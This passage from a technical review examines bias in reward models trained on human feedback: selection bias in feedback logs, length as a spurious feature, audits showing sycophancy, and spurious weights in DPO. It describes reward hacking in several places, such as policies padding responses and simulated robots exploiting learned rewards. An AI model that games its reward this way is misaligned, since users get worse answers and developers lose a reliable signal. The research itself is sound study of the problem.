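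It is not always clear what should count as an error, though. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so a rater who chooses empathy adds noise. But that rater may want something different, in which case the correction would erase a real disagreement. Even a perfect correction recovers only what users like, which may differ from what makes a reply good.

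### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting fails if the propensities are wrong. The obvious alternative is to fit a model that predicts the missing opinions, but that fails if the predictions are wrong. A doubly robust estimator combines the two and needs only one of them to be right. In the form that Li and colleagues give, it is

(1/N) · Σᵢ [ êᵢ + oᵢ · (eᵢ − êᵢ) / p̂ᵢ ].

Here eᵢ is the quantity of interest for reply i, such as the reward model's loss, and êᵢ is a prediction of it. The estimator starts with the prediction êᵢ for every reply. Where feedback exists, it adds the prediction error divided by the propensity.

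Feedback logs can misstate approval when users rate some kinds of prompt more often than others, even if their opinion of a response doesn't affect whether they rate it. Suppose users like 80% of 500 answers to factual questions and leave feedback on 40% of them, but like only 40% of 500 replies in open conversation and leave feedback on 10%. True approval is 60%, but the log contains 180 likes among 250 records, or 72%, because factual questions are overrepresented.

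| Predicted approval (factual, open) | Estimated propensity (factual, open) | Predicted likes | Correction | Estimated likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 80%, 40% | Wrong: 25%, 25% | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Wrong: 70%, 70% | Right: 40%, 10% | 700 | +50 − 150 | 600 |
| Wrong: 70%, 70% | Wrong: 25%, 25% | 700 | +80 − 60 | 720 |

When the predictions are right, their errors average zero however the estimator weights them. When the propensities are right, the weighted errors measure the predictions' total error, so adding them cancels it. When both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong too, and here it is back at the raw 72%.

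Double robustness doesn't correct the bias in the earlier example, in which displeased users were more likely to respond. A prediction model fitted to that log would predict 37.5% approval, and a propensity model would estimate a 32% chance of responding for every user. Both are wrong because they miss this difference in response rates, and the combined estimate is again 37.5%.

### Tests with simulated clicks

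Wang, Pan and colleagues measured CausalRM's mean absolute error as 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They also trained policies with its rewards and reported gains of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, which test how safely a model handles harmful requests.

HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF do not record clicks, copies or upvotes, so researchers have to simulate them from the scores in each dataset. Human annotators gave the scores in HelpSteer, GPT-4 gave them in UltraFeedback, and people working with an AI model gave them in PKU-SafeRLHF.

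A companion paper from an overlapping group describes one such simulation in detail. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study logs that contain no dislikes at all, such as records of which replies users copied. A user who doesn't copy a reply may still have found it useful. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a copy happens only when the user both likes the reply and is inclined to act. Given the text x, it treats these as independent:

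P(copy | x) = P(like | x) · P(act | x).

If users copy 20% of some kind of reply, they may like 20% and copy all of those, or they may like all of them and copy one in five. The log records only the product of the two rates, so swapping them would fit the data equally well. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the method has already correctly sorted the uncopied replies into liked and disliked.

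The simulation splits each dataset's scores at the median into likes and dislikes, then uses a formula to decide which liked replies are copied. Simulated users are less likely to act on replies they dislike, but this has no effect on the log because disliked replies are never copied in the model. Every liked reply therefore has the same chance of being copied. This leaves out the situation used to motivate the method, in which people often copy answers to factual questions and rarely copy anything from open conversation.

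The table shows how well the reward models predicted the true labels, measured by R².

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The two standard corrections helped little and sometimes made results worse. In these comparisons, they still counted a lack of feedback as dislike, and weighting can't fix a wrong label. ImplicitRM's rewards also produced safer policies. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and DeepSeek-V3.2 judging the replies, the HarmBench safety score was 0.84 with the simplest method and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

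### Training a policy on logged reactions

A developer can also skip the reward model and estimate how people would react if a new policy π replaced the model π₀ that wrote the logged replies. Causal preference optimization takes this approach. Its basic tool is again a weight, the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), so a reply that the new policy would produce three times as often counts three times as much.

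For long replies these ratios can become enormous, because they multiply over every token, and a few records then dominate the estimate. A doubly robust version adds a model g(x,y) that predicts the reaction R:

V(π) = E over replies from π of [g(x,y)] + E over the log of [ (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) · (R − g(x,y)) ].

If g is accurate, the ratios multiply only small errors, which makes the estimate more stable. If g is wrong but the ratios are right, the second term corrects for g's errors.

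*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to preference data. Many existing algorithms are sensitive to errors in the preference model, such as Bradley–Terry, or in the reference policy. The paper's algorithm converges on the right answer as data accumulate if either of the two is correct, and it did better than leading alternatives in the paper's tests. Developers can compute the reference probabilities exactly if they sampled all the responses from one known model, but have to estimate them if they gathered responses from many sources.

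These ratios correct for which replies the old model tended to write, but a log of voluntary feedback also needs a correction for which users gave no feedback.

### Missing variables and missing combinations

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are professionals. They like 80% of its technical replies and leave feedback on 40%, whereas the other users like 30% and leave feedback on 10%. True approval is 55%, but approval in the log is 70%. If the developer knows who is a professional, weighting professionals' feedback by 2.5 and other users' by 10 recovers the 55%. Otherwise, a propensity model based on the text will give everyone the same weight, and a prediction model fitted to the log will mostly reflect what professionals like. As with the raters' objectives in HH-RLHF, the correction depends on a fact about the person that the log may not contain. The developer can calculate how strong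 such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn a result, but can't tell whether it exists.

Even if the developer knows who is a professional, overlap fails when the other users never leave feedback. A propensity of 0.1% is almost as bad as zero, since each click would then get a weight of 1,000. Developers can cap such weights, which makes the estimate less erratic but brings back some of the bias. A doubly robust estimator can still produce an estimate for a group that never responds, but that estimate relies entirely on the prediction model, which was trained only on other people's feedback.

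## Response length as a stand-in for quality

Even if every kind of user rated every kind of prompt, some combinations of response attributes could still be rare. Complete answers, for example, are seldom short. To separate two attributes, a reward model needs pairs in which one response is ahead on the first attribute and the other is ahead on the second, and such pairs become rarer as the attributes become more closely correlated.

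Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out how rare for their UltraFeedback experiment, whose labelling formula weighted truthfulness by one quarter and instruction following by three quarters. Suppose response A is two points ahead of B on truthfulness and one point ahead on instruction following. A wins under any positive weights, so the label gives no information about what the weights are. If A is instead two points ahead on truthfulness and one point behind on instruction following, it loses by 0.25 under the true formula but would win by 0.5 if the weights were equal. Only pairs of this second kind can correct a reward model that has the weights wrong. If the differences in the two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

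1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

The two scores point in opposite directions in 50% of pairs when the correlation between them is 0, 28% when it is 0.63 (the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole) and 14% when it is 0.9. At 0.9, a training set of 15,000 pairs contains about 2,150 of these informative pairs. Accuracy fell most on a test made up entirely of such pairs. It fell much less on pairs like those in the training data, because a reward model with the wrong weights still ranks most of them correctly.

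Truthfulness and instruction following both counted towards the reward in that experiment, so a reward model that failed to separate them still rewarded something good. Failing to separate completeness from length is worse, because a policy can write longer responses that are no more complete.

### Early evidence

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the human choices in HH-RLHF and used it to score 4,000 responses from a language model. The scores had a strong positive correlation with response length. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that length often affected the results of RLHF more than other features did, and that much of the apparent improvement came from longer responses.

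These findings helped make length the standard example of a spurious feature, but a plot of scores against lengths is weak evidence by itself. The longer answers may be better, and the plot also mixes responses to different prompts. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 3 points to every response to an essay prompt without changing any predicted choice. Because essays are longer than answers to factual questions, the plot would then slope upwards even if length made no difference to any comparison.

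We also don't know how much of the pattern comes from the raters. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, write that human annotators often prefer longer responses even when the content is the same, and cite two papers from 2023. Shen and colleagues measured a reward model's scores and treated annotators' preference for longer text as expected. Saito and colleagues studied verbosity bias in labels from language models. A direct test would ask people to choose between responses with the same content and different lengths. Without one, we can't tell whether a reward model learned to favour length from raters who like long answers or from raters who like complete answers, which happen to be long.

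### Rewriting a response, then rewriting it again

The effect of length on a reward model's scores is easy to measure. A researcher produces a counterfactual rewrite of a response that is longer but otherwise the same, then subtracts the original's score from the rewrite's. The average difference over many responses estimates the effect of length on the reward. Both versions answer the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

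It is difficult to keep a rewritten response "otherwise the same". A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may also correct the grammar, change the tone or add a fact. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use such edits to find which surface patterns text classifiers depend on. They acknowledge that an edit can remove the intended pattern but can't hold every other property of the text fixed. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed their automatic checks, the original label was still correct for 94. The other six changed the meaning enough to change the correct label.

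Suppose the rewriting model tidies every text it rewrites, which adds 0.5 to the reward, while the extra length adds only 0.2. A short original that scores 1.0 becomes a longer version that scores 1.7, so the estimated effect of length is 0.7. Reber and colleagues (2025) proposed rewriting the rewrite, so the same model shortens the longer version back to the original length. This second rewrite is also tidied, so it scores 1.5. The difference between the two rewrites is 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, which is the correct effect of length.

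Comparing two rewrites isolates the effect of length if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, but these side effects often differ. A model may add an explanation when it lengthens an answer and cut it when it shortens the answer again. Only one of the two rewrites then contains the explanation, so the estimated effect of length still includes the explanation's value.

### An audit of five reward models

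Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used rewrites to audit five reward models. Four are recent and perform at or near the state of the art, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote many solutions to each of a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers checked the answers and picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. Llama then wrote a longer version of each correct solution, averaging 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the original correct solution and then the longer version. The known answers determined which solution was better, so the tests used no human raters.

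The table also includes three other tests from the audit. In the first, the correct answer begins with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". In the second, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right. In the third, the question lists the possible answers, with the correct one either first or last.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Points lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Gap between first and last position, maths (points) |
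|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% | 37.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% | 4.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% | 7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% | 18.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% | 24.3 |

The DeBERTa model does no better than chance when the two solutions have similar lengths. Its 83.7% accuracy in the next column comes from favouring the longer text, which is always the correct one in this test. The four recent models have the opposite bias. Making a correct solution longer lowered their accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points, because they more often scored a concise wrong solution above it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

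The rewrites changed more than length, because Llama was instructed to add explanation, context and detail on each step. If the extra explanation has some value, the recent models penalise length itself more than the table suggests. But a small language model that writes nearly three times as much has more chances to get a step wrong, which would justify a lower score.

In the score plot, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompt. But in the rewrite test, lengthening a correct maths solution made it less likely to win. These results can both be right, because the benchmark's longer responses may be better or may answer different prompts, and length may also matter differently in maths.

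Hedging caused an average drop of 22.6 points across the five models. A reward model can reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged one, but these models often scored a hedged correct answer below a wrong one. The order test is the clearest of the tests because moving an option within a list doesn't change which answer is right.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward favors the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, computed how probable each response was under each of ten language models compared with the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, and some were between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers interpreted this as sensitivity to style, but they didn't use rewrites here to hold quality fixed, so the correlations may be partly due to some models writing better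 answers.

Other evidence that recent reward models penalise length is much weaker. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured an effect of −1.13 standard deviations for an earlier Skywork model and −0.02 for ArmoRM, another reward model, using only three pairs of texts for each. Nadaf also found that adding a direction corresponding to verbosity to the Skywork model's internal activations raised the reward. This seems to contradict the first result, but the directions for hedging, formality and three other concepts also raised the reward, so all six directions may share a component that has little to do with verbosity. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer maths solutions, but they averaged the scores over different problems, and harder problems probably have longer solutions.

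### When longer answers contain more

People often ask questions to learn something, and a reply that gives more information usually needs more words. Higher average scores for longer answers may therefore be justified, and a developer who removes the whole correlation between length and score will also remove some real quality.

Suppose completeness is worth 1 and length is worth nothing, and 80% of long answers are complete but only 20% of short ones are. The correct scores average 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones. Any correction should preserve this gap of 0.6, because it comes entirely from completeness. If the reward model also adds a bonus of 0.3 for length, the gap widens to 0.9. The right correction subtracts 0.3 from long answers. A developer who aims for equal averages will subtract 0.9, and a long, complete answer will then score 1 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.4, which is 0.6 less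 than a short, complete one. If the reference model produces these two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the best policy will produce the short one about 400 times as often.

The four recent models in the audit behave as if something like this had happened to them, although nobody has traced their penalty to a particular step in training.

A better aim is for length to make no difference when the content is the same. Fein and colleagues adopt a version of this, in which length should not change the reward when correctness is fixed, though the two may still be correlated overall. Maths problems suit this test because the answers are easy to check. But two correct solutions can differ in how well they explain the method, which matters a lot to a student and very little to someone who only wants the number. Useful explanation should raise the reward on prompts that call for it, but words that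 help nobody should not, even if raters like them.

A reward model that has overcorrected for length bias can still score well on a benchmark. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2 for surface patterns and found that length and formatting were mostly associated with the rejected responses in its "Focus" subset. A model that penalises length can therefore do well on that subset without judging the content.

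### Training pairs that separate length from content

Kim and colleagues try to supply the comparisons that natural data lack. From a collection of seven preference datasets, they chose 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They then used GPT-4o-mini to generate about 474,000 variants that changed only the length and about 471,000 that changed only the content. A classifier filtered out failed edits.

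The researchers use the first set of variants to diagnose length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long response A above a shorter response B. The researchers replace A with a version cut to B's length and count a flip if the model now prefers B. If more than half of the variants for a pair produce flips, they attribute the original preference to length, as they did for 47% of pairs. The new training data then include the shortened A against B, with B labelled as better, and A against a version of itself with the same length but worse content, with A labelled as better. A long response can therefore still win if its content is better.

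No person judged the new pairs. For the diagnosis, the researchers replaced the original preference labels with scores from a reference reward model, and used the same model to determine whether a preference had flipped. A flip shows that this model responds to the edit. To conclude that B is better, we also have to trust the model to judge content once the lengths match, and trust that GPT-4o-mini cut nothing of value from A.

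To test the retrained model on human labels, Kim and colleagues used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between replies from two models. They kept only comparisons in which the user had chosen a much shorter reply. The original reward model agreed with the user 24.9% of the time, and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining removed most of the bias, but random guessing would also give about 50%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. The retrained model seems to have lost its preference for length without becoming much better at recognising good answers.

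The policies improved more than these figures suggest. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the replies, the win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 28.5% with the original reward model to 32.6% with the retrained one, even though the average reply became 45% shorter. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The unadjusted gain is more reassuring because the length adjustment can't account for it.

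RRM, a method from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), avoids rewriting by reusing responses to other prompts. It adds pairs of these responses to the training data and labels them by rule. Suppose one prompt asks for a pasta recipe and another asks about income tax. Two tax answers placed under the recipe prompt form a neutral pair. The method labels this pair a tie because neither response answers the prompt, even if one is longer and won under its own prompt. A recipe and a tax answer placed under the recipe prompt form a shuffled pair, which the recipe wins regardless of length. A reward model that adds a fixed bonus for length will make errors on both kinds of pair. In the researchers' experiments, the added pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, and the length-adjusted win rate of a policy trained with it from 33.5% to 52.5%.

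Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this method assumes features that don't depend on the prompt are spurious. Clear writing is a counterexample, because it improves answers to almost any question, yet the neutral pairs train the reward model to ignore it in off-topic answers. The pairs also show only that length is worthless in irrelevant answers, so a flexible reward model could learn this and still reward padding in relevant ones.

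### Making the reward ignore length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, keep the data as they are and change the loss. They want the reward to be counterfactually invariant, which means that

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′,

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the length were z. They consider it too hard to write the counterfactual responses, so they use a condition that follows from invariance in their causal diagram, namely that the reward must be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and minimise

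L_R + λ · Σ over bins m, m′ of MMD(P_m(r), P_m′(r)).

L_R is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A larger λ penalizes differences between bins more heavily. The paper reports that the method reduced length bias, sycophancy and two other biases in tests on synthetic and real data.

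Independence doesn't guarantee invariance, as the researchers acknowledge. Adding words could raise the reward of half the responses and lower that of the other half while the distributions stayed equal. The example with complete and incomplete answers shows a more serious problem. Its correct scores are invariant to length but average 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, so the penalty would push the reward model away from the correct scores. The causal diagram excludes this case by assuming that any aspect of a response that length doesn't influence is also statistically unrelated to length. That assumption is unlikely to hold if the language models that write the most complete answers also write the longest ones.

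Wang, Zhao and colleagues also test a version that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Because complete answers win more often, this removes some, but not all, of the difference in completeness from the comparison. Both versions still pool responses to different prompts, whereas a reward model in use has to rank responses to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues make a similar criticism of corrections that adjust for the overall relationship between length and reward.

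Their own correction starts from the rewritten maths solutions. They average the reward model's final internal activations over the verbose solutions, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that separates the two groups. For any new response with activations h, they then compute the reward from

h − (p · h) p,

which removes the component of h along p. Accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, while accuracy with concise ones hardly changed. For the DeBERTa model it fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as one would expect if length had been doing all the work.

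They also used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each problem in a new set of maths problems. The average correlation between reward and length within a problem fell in magnitude from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique failed for agreement with users, because it made a reward model less likely to favour answers that agreed with users, even when the users were right.

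Both methods require the developer to name the attribute first. Yang and colleagues designed CausalRM to avoid this. It splits its internal representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. An adversarial network is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, and training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. A penalty also limits how much information each part can carry.

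Policies trained with CausalRM, using preference data that other researchers had built from maths problems, answered 74.0% of similar test problems correctly, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with a standard reward model. CausalRM predicted the human choices in HH-RLHF with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the standard model. The average reward it gave maths solutions varied very little with their length.

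It isn't obvious why length should end up in the part that the reward doesn't use. If longer responses win more often in the training data, length helps to predict preferences, so training moves it from the non-causal part towards the causal one. The limit on information may remove some of it again, but nothing in the preference data shows that length is the attribute to discard.

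## Why more comparisons may not remove a spurious feature

If a reward model favours long answers, collecting more comparisons helps when the bias came from having too few informative pairs, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with UltraFeedback. But sometimes the reward model that best fits unlimited data still gives weight to a spurious feature.

Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers can easily miss this problem. Some of the rewards they learned from formula-labelled comparisons of simulated robots predicted new comparisons with very little error, yet robots trained to maximise them behaved badly. Optimisation took the robots into situations that were unlike those in the comparisons and had a high learned reward but a low true reward. Testing on new comparisons did not reveal this because nuisance features predicted the winner as well there as in training. Misidentification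 got worse when the labels were noisy or when the reward model could see only part of the robot's state.

### A theory with fixed features

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, set out to prove that preference fine-tuning picks up spurious features even with unlimited data. They study DPO for a log-linear policy,

π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θ · φ(x,y)),

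where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of numbers describing the response, such as its accuracy and its length, and θ contains a weight for each. Training can change the weights but not the features, which is a simplification, since a language model can also learn new features.

If Δφ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, and θ is the trained model's weights minus the reference model's, then the DPO loss is −log σ(β θ · Δφ). When β = 1, this is the same logistic regression that fits a weighted-sum reward model.

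Logistic regression has no closed-form solution in general. Moya and colleagues therefore assume that the margins β θ · Δφ stay small, which allows them to replace σ(z) with the straight line 1/2 + z/4. The gradient of the average loss becomes −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ, and it is zero when

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Here μ is the average of Δφ, or how much more of each feature the preferred responses have than the rejected ones. Σ is the average of Δφ Δφᵀ, which measures how much each feature differs within pairs and how much differences in one feature go with differences in another. Both are averages over unlimited data, so the solution has no sampling error.

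Suppose there is one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, and that their differences within pairs have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The weight on the spurious feature is then

θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²).

Moya and colleagues split the general version of this expression into two terms. The μ_s term is the mean bias, which arises because preferred responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The ρμ_c term is the correlation leakage, which arises because the spurious feature varies with the causal one. They show in Theorem 4.1 that if either μ_s or ρ is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is nonzero for all values of μ and Σ except a set of measure zero where the two terms cancel.

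They then ask what this weight costs after a deployment shift. Let J_Q(θ) be the average log-likelihood of preferences in deployment, θ_Q the best weights there, θ_P the best weights for unlimited training data, and θ̂ the weights learned from n comparisons. The total shortfall is

J_Q(θ_Q) − J_Q(θ̂) = [J_Q(θ_Q) − J_Q(θ_P)] + [J_Q(θ_P) − J_Q(θ̂)].

The second bracket is estimation error, and their bound on it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The first bracket doesn't depend on n. If the average differences in the causal features stay the same, moving from training to deployment changes the objective by about (β/2) · θ_s · (change in μ_s). A spurious weight therefore does harm only when the feature's link to good responses is weaker in deployment than in training, or reversed.

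### When the two terms cancel

The theorem lets μ and Σ take any values independently. In real comparisons they are connected, because the raters' choices determine which response in each pair counts as preferred. The paper doesn't include the following check, which needs only its equations and the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose raters follow Bradley–Terry and care only about causal features, so the true weights θ† have a zero for every spurious feature. This is also how the paper defines its ground truth. Take a random pair whose features differ by D. A rater picks the first response with probability σ(β θ† · D), so the preferred-minus-rejected difference averages D · [2σ(β θ† · D) − 1]. For small margins, this is about D · (β θ† · D)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

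μ = (β/2)Σθ†.

Substituting this into Σθ = (2/β)μ gives θ = θ†. The spurious weight is therefore zero for every invertible Σ, no matter how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the causal one. This result does not depend on the straight-line approximation, because logistic regression recovers the true weights from unlimited data whenever the model is correct. The paper's proof excludes exact cancellation as a measure-zero case, but that case includes every dataset from unbiased Bradley–Terry raters whose preferences depend only on the listed features.

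For example, let β = 1, the true weights be (1, 0) and the correlation be 0.8. Then μ = (0.5, 0.4). Preferred responses have more of the spurious feature, and that feature correlates with the causal one, so both of the theorem's conditions hold. The two terms are equal, so the spurious weight is 2.22 − 2.22 = 0.

The numerator μ_s − ρμ_c explains the cancellation. It measures how much more of the spurious feature the winners have than their lead on the causal feature would predict. If it isn't zero, something other than the causal feature connects the spurious feature with winning. In pure mean bias, the two features are uncorrelated but winners have more of the spurious one, so raters like either that feature or something that accompanies it. In pure leakage, the features are positively correlated but winners have no more of the spurious one than losers, so raters must be choosing against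 it or against something that accompanies it.

Suppose quality has a second cause, u, which matters to raters as much as c does but is missing from the feature list. Its covariance is 0.3 with the spurious feature and 0 with c. Winners now tend to score higher on u as well, which slightly increases their lead on the spurious feature, and μ becomes (0.5, 0.55). The fitted weights are about (0.33, 0.83), so the spurious feature gets two and a half times the weight of the causal one, although no rater cares about it.

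This weak covariance has a large effect because the spurious feature is the only clue to u. Once we subtract the part of s that c predicts, which is 0.8c, the remainder has a variance of 0.36 and a covariance of 0.3 with u, so its best weight is 0.3/0.36 = 0.83. The weight on c then falls by 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.67 to offset the 0.8c already included in s. A full logistic fit would make both weights somewhat smaller but keep their ratio, provided the features are normally distributed.

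With normally distributed features, these weights rank 79% of pairs in the order of their true quality, c + u, compared with 75% for c alone. A developer who tested both on pairs like the training data would have good reason to choose the fitted weights. But if the spurious feature's relationship with quality reverses, the fitted weights rank only 26% of pairs correctly, while c alone still ranks 75% correctly.

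At least four conditions can keep a spurious weight above zero:

- **Biased raters.** If raters like long answers, the fit recovers how much they like them.
- **Omitted causes.** The feature list leaves out something that affects quality, as it left out u in the example, or measures it with error.
- **The wrong functional form.** Suppose travellers mind a hotel's price only when it exceeds their budget, but the model must subtract the same amount for every extra dollar. A feature that tracks whether hotels are within budget, such as the chain's reputation, will get some of the credit.
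- **Short or restricted training.** The weights may not have reached the solution when training stops, or a penalty may hold them back.

The last condition can matter even when the final spurious weight would be zero. In the first example, gradient descent from the reference model starts in the direction of μ, which is (0.5, 0.4). Under the linear approximation, the spurious weight rises to about 0.34 before it starts to fall, when the causal weight is only 0.58. The spurious weight drops below 0.01 after about 14 times as many steps as it took to peak. If a developer stops early, the model will keep a spurious weight that more training on the same data would have removed.

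Omitted causes are hard to rule out for language models. A reward model receives the whole response, but the text doesn't show whether a date in it is right. If raters looked the date up and the reward model lacks that information, correctness is an omitted cause of their preferences, and the model may attribute some of its effect to a confident tone. More comparisons of the same kind may not change that, but a reward model that could check facts might.

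Part of the deployment error shrinks with more data and part doesn't. If the raters' true weights are the same everywhere and the model can represent them, then θ_P and θ_Q are equal and the part that doesn't shrink is zero.

### Where the experiments get their spurious weights

Moya and colleagues ran experiments with linear models, a small neural network and a language model, and found spurious weights in all of them. They computed every label with formulas. Their appendices describe how they generated the data, and most of the experiments meet at least one of the four conditions.

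In the main linear set-up, the simulated raters are biased because they respond to the full difference between the responses, including its spurious part, whereas the theory assumes that spurious features don't affect preferences. One additional run used labels that depended only on causal features. The spurious weight rose, then drifted down, and was still above the theoretical prediction after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. The slow decline in the example above suggests another explanation, that training hadn't finished.

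Another linear experiment used causal labels and reversed the spurious features at test time. As the training set grew to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on the reversed test levelled off just below 50%. The researchers had capped the overall size of the weights. A cap can keep a spurious weight above zero because, for the same total size, sharing the weight between two correlated features produces larger margins than putting it all on one. In a separate test of reward learning, one spurious feature changed whenever a particular causal feature did, so the overlap assumption did not hold.

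In the neural network simulation, each response has a hidden quality that determines the labels. Ten causal features measure this quality, each with noise as large as the variation in quality itself, while one shortcut feature tracks it almost without noise. A fixed random network then mixes all the features, so the model being trained never sees them separately. On a test with the spurious features reversed, accuracy was about 25% with either 2,000 or 128,000 training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a case of omitted causes because the causal features contain only part of what determines the labels, and the shortcut supplies the rest.

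The language-model experiment used pairs of hotel descriptions. A formula calculated each hotel's value to a traveller from its price, distance, star rating and amenities, and the more valuable hotel in each pair was labelled as better. Seven other fields, including the building's age, the lobby's size and the street number, had no effect on value but correlated with it almost perfectly in training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 pairs. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the seven fields were unrelated to value, and 64% when their relationship with value was reversed.

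The descriptions contain everything that determines a hotel's value. But to use that information, the model has to learn the formula and combine several attributes, while any one of the seven fields nearly gives the answer by itself. The model also trained for only one pass through the data. The number of ordinary pairs stayed at 5,000, so the experiment doesn't show whether more of them would have helped.

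Together, the theory and the neural-network experiment support the conclusion that more comparisons don't remove a spurious feature if it predicts choices better than the causal features available to the model can. This conclusion is narrower than the one the theorem suggests.

### Training on ties

To reduce spurious weights, Moya and colleagues add ties to the training data, which are pairs of responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features. A coin toss decides which response in each pair counts as preferred, and the training loss stays the same. If m is the model's reward gap between the two responses, the average loss over both outcomes of the toss is

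−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. The causal features of the two responses match, so the only way to close the gap is to shrink the spurious weights.

In terms of the earlier equation, random labels mean that ties add nothing to μ, and they add to Σ only where spurious features are concerned. If ordinary comparisons make up a fraction α of the data, the solution satisfies

[αΣ + (1 − α)Σ_tie] θ = (2α/β)μ.

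If 30% of the training pairs in the example with the omitted cause are ties whose spurious differences have variance 1, the causal feature regains much of the weight it had lost. Its weight rises from 0.33 to 0.70, and the spurious feature's weight falls from 0.83 to 0.38. If the variance is 5 instead, the causal weight becomes 0.90 and the spurious weight becomes 0.12.

The table compares this example with the hotel experiment, with ties again making up 30% of the data. In ties with a strong contrast, one hotel looked as good as possible on the seven irrelevant fields and the other looked as bad as possible. In the other ties, these fields followed the small remaining difference in value.

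| Training data | Spurious features as in training | Unrelated to quality | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, no ties | 79% | 58% | 26% |
| Worked example, ties | 78% | 71% | 64% |
| Hotels, no ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Hotels, ties with strong contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| Hotels, ties with weak contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The ties in the hotel experiment were approximate, since the two hotels could differ slightly in value. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64% without ties to 86% when ties made up half the data, and the first 10% of ties produced about half of that gain. The neural network's accuracy on the reversed test rose from about 25% to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

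In the hotel results, the model trained with strongly contrasting ties oddly did better when the fields were reversed than when they were unrelated to value. If the ties had only made the fields' positive weight smaller, the model would have done worse on the reversed test, so they must have changed something else as well.

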